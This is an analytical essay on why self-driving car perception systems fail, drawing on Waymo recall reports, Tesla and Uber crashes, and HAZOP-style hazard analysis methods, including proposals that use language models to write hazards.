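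The clearest failure outside perception involved a pickup truck in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, with part of it sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming from behind touched the pickup, and a second Waymo car did the same a few minutes later. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes both collisions to a wrong prediction of where the towed vehicle would go, and mentions no missed detection. In its public account, Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

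The guideword "reverse" could have prompted a test with such a vehicle, but a tester who only compared the detector's boxes with the true ones would probably have passed the system, because the error came in the step after detection. The tester would have had to check the predicted paths as well to catch it.

A flooded road led to a similar result in April 2026. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car correctly detected water that might be impassable on a road with a 40 mph limit, but drove on at reduced speed. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain (the conditions under which the system is designed to work) but did not change the cars' perception.

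Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers two kinds of event that should be classified differently. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, cars drove past ramp closure signs that the system had not recognised and into freeway construction zones. Waymo mentions no glare or obstruction, and its remedy included better recognition of construction zones, so a learned failure is the most likely explanation, though the notice doesn't show that the training data were to blame. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo says the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards (a planning error), failed to recognise the zone (a perception error), or both.

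Cars continued to enter closed freeway lanes after the earlier remedy, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars in November as a result. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California had by then barred the cars from its freeways and that Waymo was still working on a remedy. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. It also describes a car that tried to get around a rolling roadblock, in which police cars hold back the traffic behind them. The system has to infer such a closure from how the police cars drive, which no guideword about light or geometry covers.

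Waymo's cars also hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company blames either the way the system detected the object or the way it responded, which covers nearly every possibility. A chain could even be an optical problem. If a camera has 2,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, each pixel covers about 0.03 degrees, and a chain 1 centimetre thick is about one pixel wide at 20 metres. A gate with bars 10 centimetres thick would be much harder to blame on the camera. (These figures are only illustrative, and lidar has limits of its own.)

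The table sorts these cases together with several harder ones.

| Case | What the sensors received | What the system reported | Finding so far | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | A woman crossing with a bicycle | An object whose class kept changing | Misclassification was one factor | Learned, probably |
| Tesla and overturned truck, Taiwan, 2020 | Truck visible on video; car's own data unpublished | Unknown | Competing explanations only | Cannot be told |
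| Tesla FSD in glare, fog and dust | Degraded images | Late or missing warnings; some vehicles ahead missed | Inquiry under way | Cannot be told: optical or joint |
| Waymo and towed pickup, 2023 | A pickup facing backwards at an angle | A wrong future path | Prediction error | Not a perception failure |
| Waymo and utility pole, 2024 | A wooden pole in an alley | An object with a low damage score | Score and map both contributed | Cannot be told |
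| Waymo, gates and chains, 2022–2024 | Thin or gate-like barriers | Unknown | Detection or response | Cannot be told |
| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | A bus with lights flashing or stop arm out | The bus, then a risk of blocking it | Side effect of a change in prediction | Not a perception failure |
| Waymo and school buses, after the remedy | A stopped school bus | Unknown | Inquiry under way | Cannot be told |
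| Waymo, ramp closures, April 2026 | Closure signs | No closure | Recognition failure | Learned, probably |
| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Water across the lane | Possibly impassable water | Car slowed but did not stop | Not a perception failure |
| Waymo and police officer, May 2026 | An officer, then traffic in front of the officer | An order to stop, then a clear junction | Car moved off too early | Joint, probably |
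| Waymo, lane closures, May 2026 | Cones | Unknown | Recognition, priorities or both | Cannot be told |

No case is classified as purely optical, partly because it is hard to prove that no other network could have succeeded. Waymo's lidar and radar may also compensate for its cameras, so an optical failure in a camera does not necessarily lead to a crash.

### The utility pole

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car that was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could occur if four conditions held at once:

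- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The notice doesn't define "damage score", but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision would do, which would let a car drive over a paper bag without braking. If so, the system detected the pole but rated it harmless.

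On the counterfactual account, each of these conditions was a cause, because the car would not have hit the pole if any one of them had been absent. Waymo updated both the software and the map, and a correct map might have kept the car away from the pole regardless of the score. A label such as "learned" would therefore leave out much of the explanation even if it were right.

The notice doesn't mention poor light, and the system had detected the object, so an optical cause looks unlikely. The low score could have come from a network trained on too few poles in roadways, which would be a learned failure. But it could also have come from a rule or threshold that an engineer chose, with no training data involved.

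The guideword "where else", applied to an object's position, suggests a pole inside the roadway, and a tester who staged that scene might well have found the fault. But the entry gives no reason to expect that a system would detect the pole and then drive into it.

### Orders and movements that a system forgets

In the crash of 8 May 2026, as AutoSpies describes it, officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction. A Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times confirms that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer.

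Whether this failure is optical or joint depends on how much of the sensor data one considers. While traffic blocked the view, the junction could have looked the same with an officer still holding up a hand as with no officer there. On those frames alone, the failure is optical. But the system had also received earlier frames showing the order to stop, and software that stored the order could have waited. Waymo has since updated its software to respond better to such orders. An unobstructed view would have helped, and presumably so would a different system, so the failure is joint if the missing memory came from training and not from a hand-written rule.

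An officer who is directing traffic remains part of the scene while a lorry blocks the view, so an accurate world model would still include the officer, even if remembering the officer's order could be considered part of planning.

The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* covers this case fairly well. The guideword "in front of", applied to an object's position, yields the case of the hidden officer, and 37 rows of the checklist concern the use of earlier frames. The analyst has to add a non-optical fact from traffic law, that an officer's order still holds when the officer is out of view.

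In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car also dropped the history of a pedestrian's movement as it repeatedly reclassified her. The car struck and killed the woman, who was crossing the road with a bicycle. Misclassification can lead to a wrong prediction of where an object will be, and Molloy and McDermid name this as one of the factors in the investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

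The history matters because the software uses it to estimate speed. Suppose a person 4 metres to the side of a car's path walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second. From two positions half a second apart, the software can estimate that speed and predict that the person will reach the path in just under three seconds. With only the latest position, it cannot estimate the speed and has to rely on assumptions about the object's class. For a vehicle, it might assume that the object will stay in its lane.

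The sensors were still detecting the woman in Tempe, since the system had an object to classify. The changing labels point to a learned failure, but discarding her tracking history with each new label was probably a design choice. Better training might have produced a stable label and preserved the history. Engineers could also have kept the history when the label changed, which would have made the misclassification less harmful.

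### School buses after the remedy

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a 20 August software release that changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way. The cars had responded to the buses at first, so on this account perception had worked.

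That account now looks incomplete. Waymo finished installing the remedy in November 2025, but The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after that. Either the remedy did not fully remove the supposed cause, or there is another cause. Waymo's notice is consistent with another cause, because its engineers found the behaviour while studying an increased rate of passing school buses, which suggests that some cars had passed buses before the August release.

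The other cause could be a perception failure. Another vehicle might hide the stop arm, or a low sun behind the bus might make the flashing lamps hard to see. Neither seems likely to explain every incident, because a school bus gives several signals at once. According to NHTSA, the bus in the Atlanta incident that prompted the first inquiry had its red lights flashing and its stop arm and crossing control arm extended.

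The cars' logs should show whether the system still registered flashing lights when a car moved off. If it did, the error came after perception; otherwise, perception failed. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA wants to identify the causes of the later incidents and that the NTSB is running its own investigation. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March 2026, but a car can pass a bus without getting one.

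### Missing outputs and missing rates

For most crashes, the public never sees the network's output. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) is based only on redacted federal records. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another fatal crash with a redacted filing. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) covers a crash in which a car turning left killed a woman, and Tesla holds the video.

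Sometimes it isn't clear whether the system was on. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, past cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that FSD was engaged, but Digital Trends notes that they had not confirmed this. There is no evidence that the crash was either a learned failure or an optical one. The well-marked closure could suggest a learned failure, while the difficulty cameras have with flares and flashing lights at night could suggest an optical one.

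NHTSA learns of many cases through its Standing General Order, under which manufacturers report crashes. When a network fails to detect a pedestrian but the car hits no one, there is usually no public record. Some crashes are also reported late. Tesla did not report the fatal Arizona crash of November 2023 until June 2024. In 2025, NHTSA began an audit of late reports (NHTSA, 2025), which Tesla blamed on a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

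A dozen cases chosen because they made the news or led to a recall give no rates either. Even a complete count of crashes would need the distance driven in each condition. Suppose a fleet has 60 crashes, nine of them in glare or fog. The crash rate in those conditions is about 3.4 times the rate elsewhere if they account for 5 per cent of the distance driven, but the two rates are equal if they account for 15 per cent. Disengagements, the occasions on which a driver or the system ends automated driving, would add many near misses, but sorting them by cause would still require the network's output or the company's own explanation.

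In its July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for much of the missing information, including the monthly mileage in each driving mode and the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for video of each crash with and without the system's annotations. The video without annotations would show whether a person could still see the vehicle ahead, and the annotated version would show whether FSD had detected it. If Tesla has the recordings and they become public, outsiders could apply the test to each of the nine crashes.

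## Semantic additions to visual hazard catalogues

Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs that the system had not recognised. Guidewords about light, air or cameras would probably not have led an analyst to expect this failure. Since 2022, several groups have proposed additions to hazard analysis that could cover such failures. Some apply guidewords to a perception system's output, and others apply them to how engineers build the network. The most recent use language models to write the hazards.

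### Guidewords for what the system reports

Molloy and McDermid apply guidewords to the world model, at the point where perception passes it to the decision-making software. An earlier version of HAZOP for software used simplified guidewords, on the assumption that the data would be simple, such as single numbers. Camera images are much richer, so Molloy and McDermid returned to the original guidewords and worked out what each could mean for a description of a scene.

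| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Misses a relevant element | A pedestrian partly hidden by trees |
| More | Reports more elements than are relevant | Joints in concrete taken for taxiway lines |
| Less | Reports fewer elements than are relevant | Some lane markings missed |
| As well as | Reports something that is not there | A cloud taken for a crossing truck |
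| Part of | Misses something that is there | A pedestrian partly hidden by another |
| Other than | Gives the wrong class | The moon taken for an amber light |
| Reverse | Gets a direction or sign wrong | A pedestrian's direction of travel reversed |
| Early | Reports an object sooner than necessary | An unnecessary response |
| Late | Reports an object too late | The woman in Tempe, identified as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact |
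| Intermittent | Finds, loses and finds an object, or keeps changing its class | The same woman, repeatedly reclassified |

The paper drops the guidewords "before" and "after" because its analysis considers only what ends up in the world model, not the order in which the system finds things. It adds "intermittent", based on experience with real malfunctions. The paper acknowledges that some of the guidewords overlap and that the list might shrink to little more than false positives and false negatives.

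The camera example is automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. It has 26 entries, each combining a guideword with one of six parameters, such as the drivable area or lane curvature. "As well as" applied to the drivable area means the system identifies another surface as road in addition to the road itself. The car might then drive onto a motorway hard shoulder, or onto a cycle lane or pavement in town.

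A learned failure would have to appear in the column for causes. All 26 entries there list "incorrect interpretation of camera data", and 14 also list environmental factors that obscure the road or degrade the image. No cause is more specific than these. An analyst learns that the system might mistake pavement for road, but not which pavements to photograph. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* gives far more detail on optical causes.

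The guidewords cover nearly every way an output can be wrong, because an analyst can say what the output should have been. A cat labelled "elephant" because of its skin texture falls under "other than", and an answer that changes when the image shifts by one pixel falls under "intermittent".

Molloy and McDermid expect the analysis to produce safety requirements, including some for the choice of training data. Their one fairly specific example is about geometric illusions, such as the one in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. These illusions can mislead networks as they do people, so Molloy and McDermid suggest training on more data from places with few straight lines and right angles. The example includes a learned cause and a remedy, but the idea came from research on illusions, not from a guideword.

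### Guidewords for how engineers build the network

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* proposes HILLS, a method for finding causes in development. It divides a system into three levels: the system as a whole, the machine-learning lifecycle (including data collection, labelling and deployment) and the inside of the model. At the lifecycle level, "less" and "more" refer to the amount of data, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Five guidewords are new: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (by an attacker) and "incapable" (for data that annotators cannot label).

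The example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a YOLO detector to find a dock.

| Level | Node | Deviation | Result | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data from camera to classifier | No action | Erratic path | No sensor data | Acoustic guidance |
| Lifecycle | Labelling | Wrong label | Low accuracy | Annotators' mistakes | Check the labels |
| Lifecycle | Labelling | Incapable label | Low accuracy | Incomplete data | Check the labels |
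| Inside the model | Feature extraction | Imprecise extraction | Wrong outputs | Too few layers | Add layers |
| Inside the model | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Lost image information | Unsuitable pooling settings | Drop pooling or change its type |

The pooling entry is closely related to the one-pixel shift, since Zhang's remedy was in effect a different type of pooling. But the entry does not mention movement, so an analyst would still have to work out the test.

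The lifecycle entries are less useful to a tester, because "low accuracy" does not specify which images are affected. None of the published examples describes a shortcut. HILLS also links hazards across levels by matching their guidewords, but the paper calls the choice of guideword "quite subjective". Two experts who pick different guidewords for the same cause would miss the link.

Other process-based analyses have the same strengths and weaknesses. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding unsafe control actions and their possible causes, with control loops for the machine-learning lifecycle. In slides from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, Chambers (2025) lists "generalisation failure" as a failure mode of automated guided vehicles, with limited exposure to novel scenarios in training as a cause, though almost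 any network has that limitation. Self-driving developer Torc has adapted failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) for machine learning. Its *Introducing The ML FMEA* notes that an annex to ISO 21448 already describes a need to analyse the offline training process.

One entry does describe a shortcut. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) analyses how people create a medical training set. It lists unbalanced, mislabelled and undersized data as hazards, along with clinical features that exist only because physicians already suspected the condition. A network could learn to detect the physicians' suspicion instead of the illness, much as the X-ray network learned to recognise hospitals. The entry is specific enough for an engineer to check by removing those features and retraining, but writing it required knowing how physicians' suspicions shape the records.

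### Hazards written by language models

Hazard analysis takes experienced people a lot of time, and software developers rarely do it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, 2025) therefore proposes using language models to automate part of STPA, with people overseeing the critical steps. That oversight seems necessary, because *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to analyse automatic emergency braking and found that ChatGPT may be too unreliable to use without human intervention.

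Newer models still have trouble with causes. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) compared nine language models with certified safety engineers on industrial hazard analyses, all concerning a car that produces drive force when it should not. The models usually identified the people at risk, but the best score for the chain of events leading to the hazard was 0.2 out of 1. They were also poor at assigning the standard's risk classes. The best F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 0.26. When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models wrongly rated 41.0 per cent of safety-relevant cases QM, up from 14.9 per cent. The benchmark does not cover perception, but a useful entry on a learned failure needs the kind of causal chain that the models got wrong.

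Agreement between models is not strong evidence that a list is complete. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), models from four vendors analysed the same systems, including emergency braking, and listed between seven and thirteen losses. All four found the same core losses, such as deaths in collisions and property damage. These are easy to think of, and models trained on similar text may overlook the same hazards. When the paper's tool analysed itself, the hazards it listed included invented safety standards and undisclosed differences between runs.

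A language model's suggestions also depend on the question it is given. *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems* (2026) uses a language model to describe camera faults and an image generator to turn the descriptions into pictures. The examples are lens blur from rain, overexposure in direct sunlight and debris that blocks part of the view, all of which CV-HAZOP covers. Human analysts who start from the sensor get similar results. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) has categories for hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, but none for faults in what a network learned.

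Language models look more useful when results from the system under test determine which of their suggestions to pursue. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) have one model write scenarios and a second criticise them. A simulator runs the revised scenarios and, depending on the results, the next ones either resemble the last or cover something new. They report finding more hazards than baseline methods. The scenarios mostly specify where things are placed, so the method is better suited to awkward layouts than to misleading textures.

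*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar loop to image networks. A user describes a group of images in words, software retrieves matching photographs from a large collection, and the user marks the network's errors. The software then searches for more images like those the network got wrong. Once a group is exhausted, GPT-3 suggests new ones. The groups that users found this way had failure rates two to three times as high as those found by automatic clustering of errors. A guideword session could supply the opening descriptions, such as "lorry on its side".

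*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) treats each caption as a hypothesis with a measurable failure rate. For a caption z and a true label y, the rate is

P(f(x) ≠ y), with x drawn from p(x | z, y)

where f(x) is the network's answer and p(x | z, y) is the distribution of pictures that an image generator produces for that caption and label. If a network mislabels 5 per cent of generated lorries but 40 per cent of those on their side, the caption has identified a weakness, provided the generator draws overturned lorries properly. Measured this way, a catalogue entry would carry a number for each network.

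Two other methods search entirely or almost entirely by text. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) gets candidate attributes from a language model and links the network to CLIP so that written descriptions can replace labelled pictures. *What could go wrong?* (2024) selects sentences that describe likely causes of failure from a broad set written by people or a language model. Neither method can select a description that is missing from its list.

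### An illustration: a location for training data and labels

The following extension is a made-up illustration and not one of the published proposals. It adds a location called "training data and labels" to CV-HAZOP, with three parameters. HAZOP needs a statement of intent for each:

- **Frequency:** each kind of object, in each view, appears often enough for the network to learn it.
- **Co-occurrence:** a cue accompanies a label about as often in training as on the road.
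- **Label set:** objects that need different responses from the car have different labels.

Five guidewords then give fifteen combinations, each with an invented example of what an analyst might write:

| Guideword | Frequency | Co-occurrence | Label set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No truck lies on its side | No tree lies on a road | Cows have no label |
| Less | Children are scarce | White coaches are scarce | Pedestrians and scooter riders share a label |
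| More | One street supplies thousands of frames | White paint goes with "lorry" too often | Two labels fit a motor rickshaw |
| Part of | Trucks appear only by day | One camera took all the coach pictures | Only some cities have labels for parked bicycles |
| Other than | Images come from Boston, use is in Singapore | Brick means "wall" in training but covers a car in use | "Pedestrian" includes printed people |

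The next table checks the extension against six failures and compares it with the existing checklist.

| Failure | Existing checklist | What the extension adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | An unexpected texture on an object | Which textures go with which labels | Whether the network relies on them |
| One-pixel shift | Sampling errors in the camera | Nothing | Sampling inside the network |
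| Rebuilt test set | Nothing specific | A comparison of old and new frequencies | How clear the images are, and how precisely anyone measured it |
| Overturned truck | An unusual orientation | A count of trucks on their side | Whether the network fails on them |
| Unknown object | An extra object in the lane | A search for objects without a label | Which of them turn up on the road |
| Printed pedestrian | An unexpected texture on a wall | A check of how annotators label posters | How the network responds to posters |

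The extension helps with five of the six, but the existing checklist already suggests a test image for four of those, so the gain is smaller than it first looks. The extension mostly adds a reference point for the word "expected", such as the number of overturned trucks in the training set.

The truck example also shows that the new location works best together with the old ones. The existing parameter "orientation" prompts the analyst to count trucks by angle, which "no" applied to frequency does not do alone. Other object parameters, such as size and texture, could guide counts in the same way.

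The result for the rebuilt test set is the weakest of the five. Even a careful comparison of frequencies could have missed the statistical error that Engstrom and colleagues found. An analyst would do better to study the one-pixel shift with HILLS, which has a level for the inside of the model.

None of this tests the extension. Anyone who chooses three parameters after reading about six failures will cover most of those failures, and the score is weak evidence of how well the parameters would cover failures that nobody has described yet.

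### Objections to semantic entries

Optical hazards have a natural boundary in the path of light from source to sensor, and 52 parameters seem to cover most of it. Semantic hazards have no such boundary, because a label could co-occur with any cue. Restricting the cues to attributes recorded in the data makes the task finite but still large. With 30 labels and 200 attributes, there are 6,000 pairs. Even if the training data and the road did not differ in any of them, a comparison at the usual 5 per cent threshold would flag about 300. An analyst can work through the most extreme pairs first, but can't claim full coverage.

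Entries also become outdated. Retraining may remove a weakness or create another, and Molloy and McDermid point out that an over-the-air update can change a car's behaviour overnight. The questions behind the entries stay useful for longer than the answers. Molloy and McDermid compare the situation with civil aviation, where standard functions have well-known hazard lists that engineers extend for new designs. The Airbus A380's steerable landing gear, for example, added the hazard of touching down with the wheels out of line. Carmakers could share the fifteen combinations in the same way and keep their own answers. Repeating the tests could also be quick. If each combination led to 20 tests with 60 images each, a network that processes 30 images a second would get through all 18,000 in ten minutes. Collecting the images would take longer, and engineers would have to keep them out of the training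 data.

Some causes of failure, such as non-robust features, have no name in human terms. For these, a catalogue could store example images or a test procedure instead of a description. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) proposes using a Bayesian network and hypothesis tests to find conditions missing from ISO 21448's list of scenario factors. Such tests can in principle show that the known factors do not account for a network's errors before anyone knows what does. This is useful, but it relies on statistical tests rather than guidewords.

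The most serious problem is that experts may list only what they already know. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) says that the success of a HAZOP depends greatly on the analysts' ability and how the team works together. Applying "No" to the label set won't remind anyone of an animal they have never imagined on a road. Outside sources can help, including insurance claims for collisions with animals, official lists of vehicle types and the strange objects that Waymo's rareness score found. Language models may help too. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained a model to ask questions that a vision-language model would get wrong. The trained model found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and they involved 11 skills that no other method had tested. However, it learned from the other model's mistakes,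 which a group of experts around a table can't do.

### Testing the additions against the optical list

Neither Molloy and McDermid nor the HILLS paper tests whether their guidewords find failures that the optical list misses, and none of the language-model studies makes that comparison. Molloy and McDermid answer the objection that competent designers would catch the problems anyway by noting that such malfunctions keep appearing in deployed cars. That shows a need for better analysis, but not that their guidewords meet it. They had begun to apply their method to a small delivery robot in a university building, and HILLS rests on one case study. Gao and colleagues come closest to a proper comparison, but they compared their method with automatic clustering, not a catalogue.

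A fair test would give several teams the same network, the same training data and the same amount of time. Half the teams would use the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* alone, and half would also use one of the additions. Both groups need the training data, because otherwise a better result might come from seeing the data rather than from the guidewords. Each team would describe 20 images on which it expected the network to fail. Other people would then collect the images without knowing which team wrote each description.

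A description could count as correct if it meets Johnson and colleagues' threshold of a 20-point drop in accuracy. Suppose a network normally misses 10 per cent of trucks but 30 per cent of those that fit a description. A test with about 60 images of each kind would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Ten teams would produce 200 descriptions. Even if none of them affected accuracy, about ten would appear significant at the 5 per cent level by chance, half of them in the harmful direction, so every apparent success would need to be tested on a second set of images.

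The most important failures to identify are those that persist in clear light with a clean lens and that no team using only the optical list found. The network's weaknesses should also be unpublished, since experts and language models may already have come across published examples such as overturned trucks and elephant-skinned cats. The organisers could search a large set of labelled road images for other groups on which the network does badly, to find out what every team missed.
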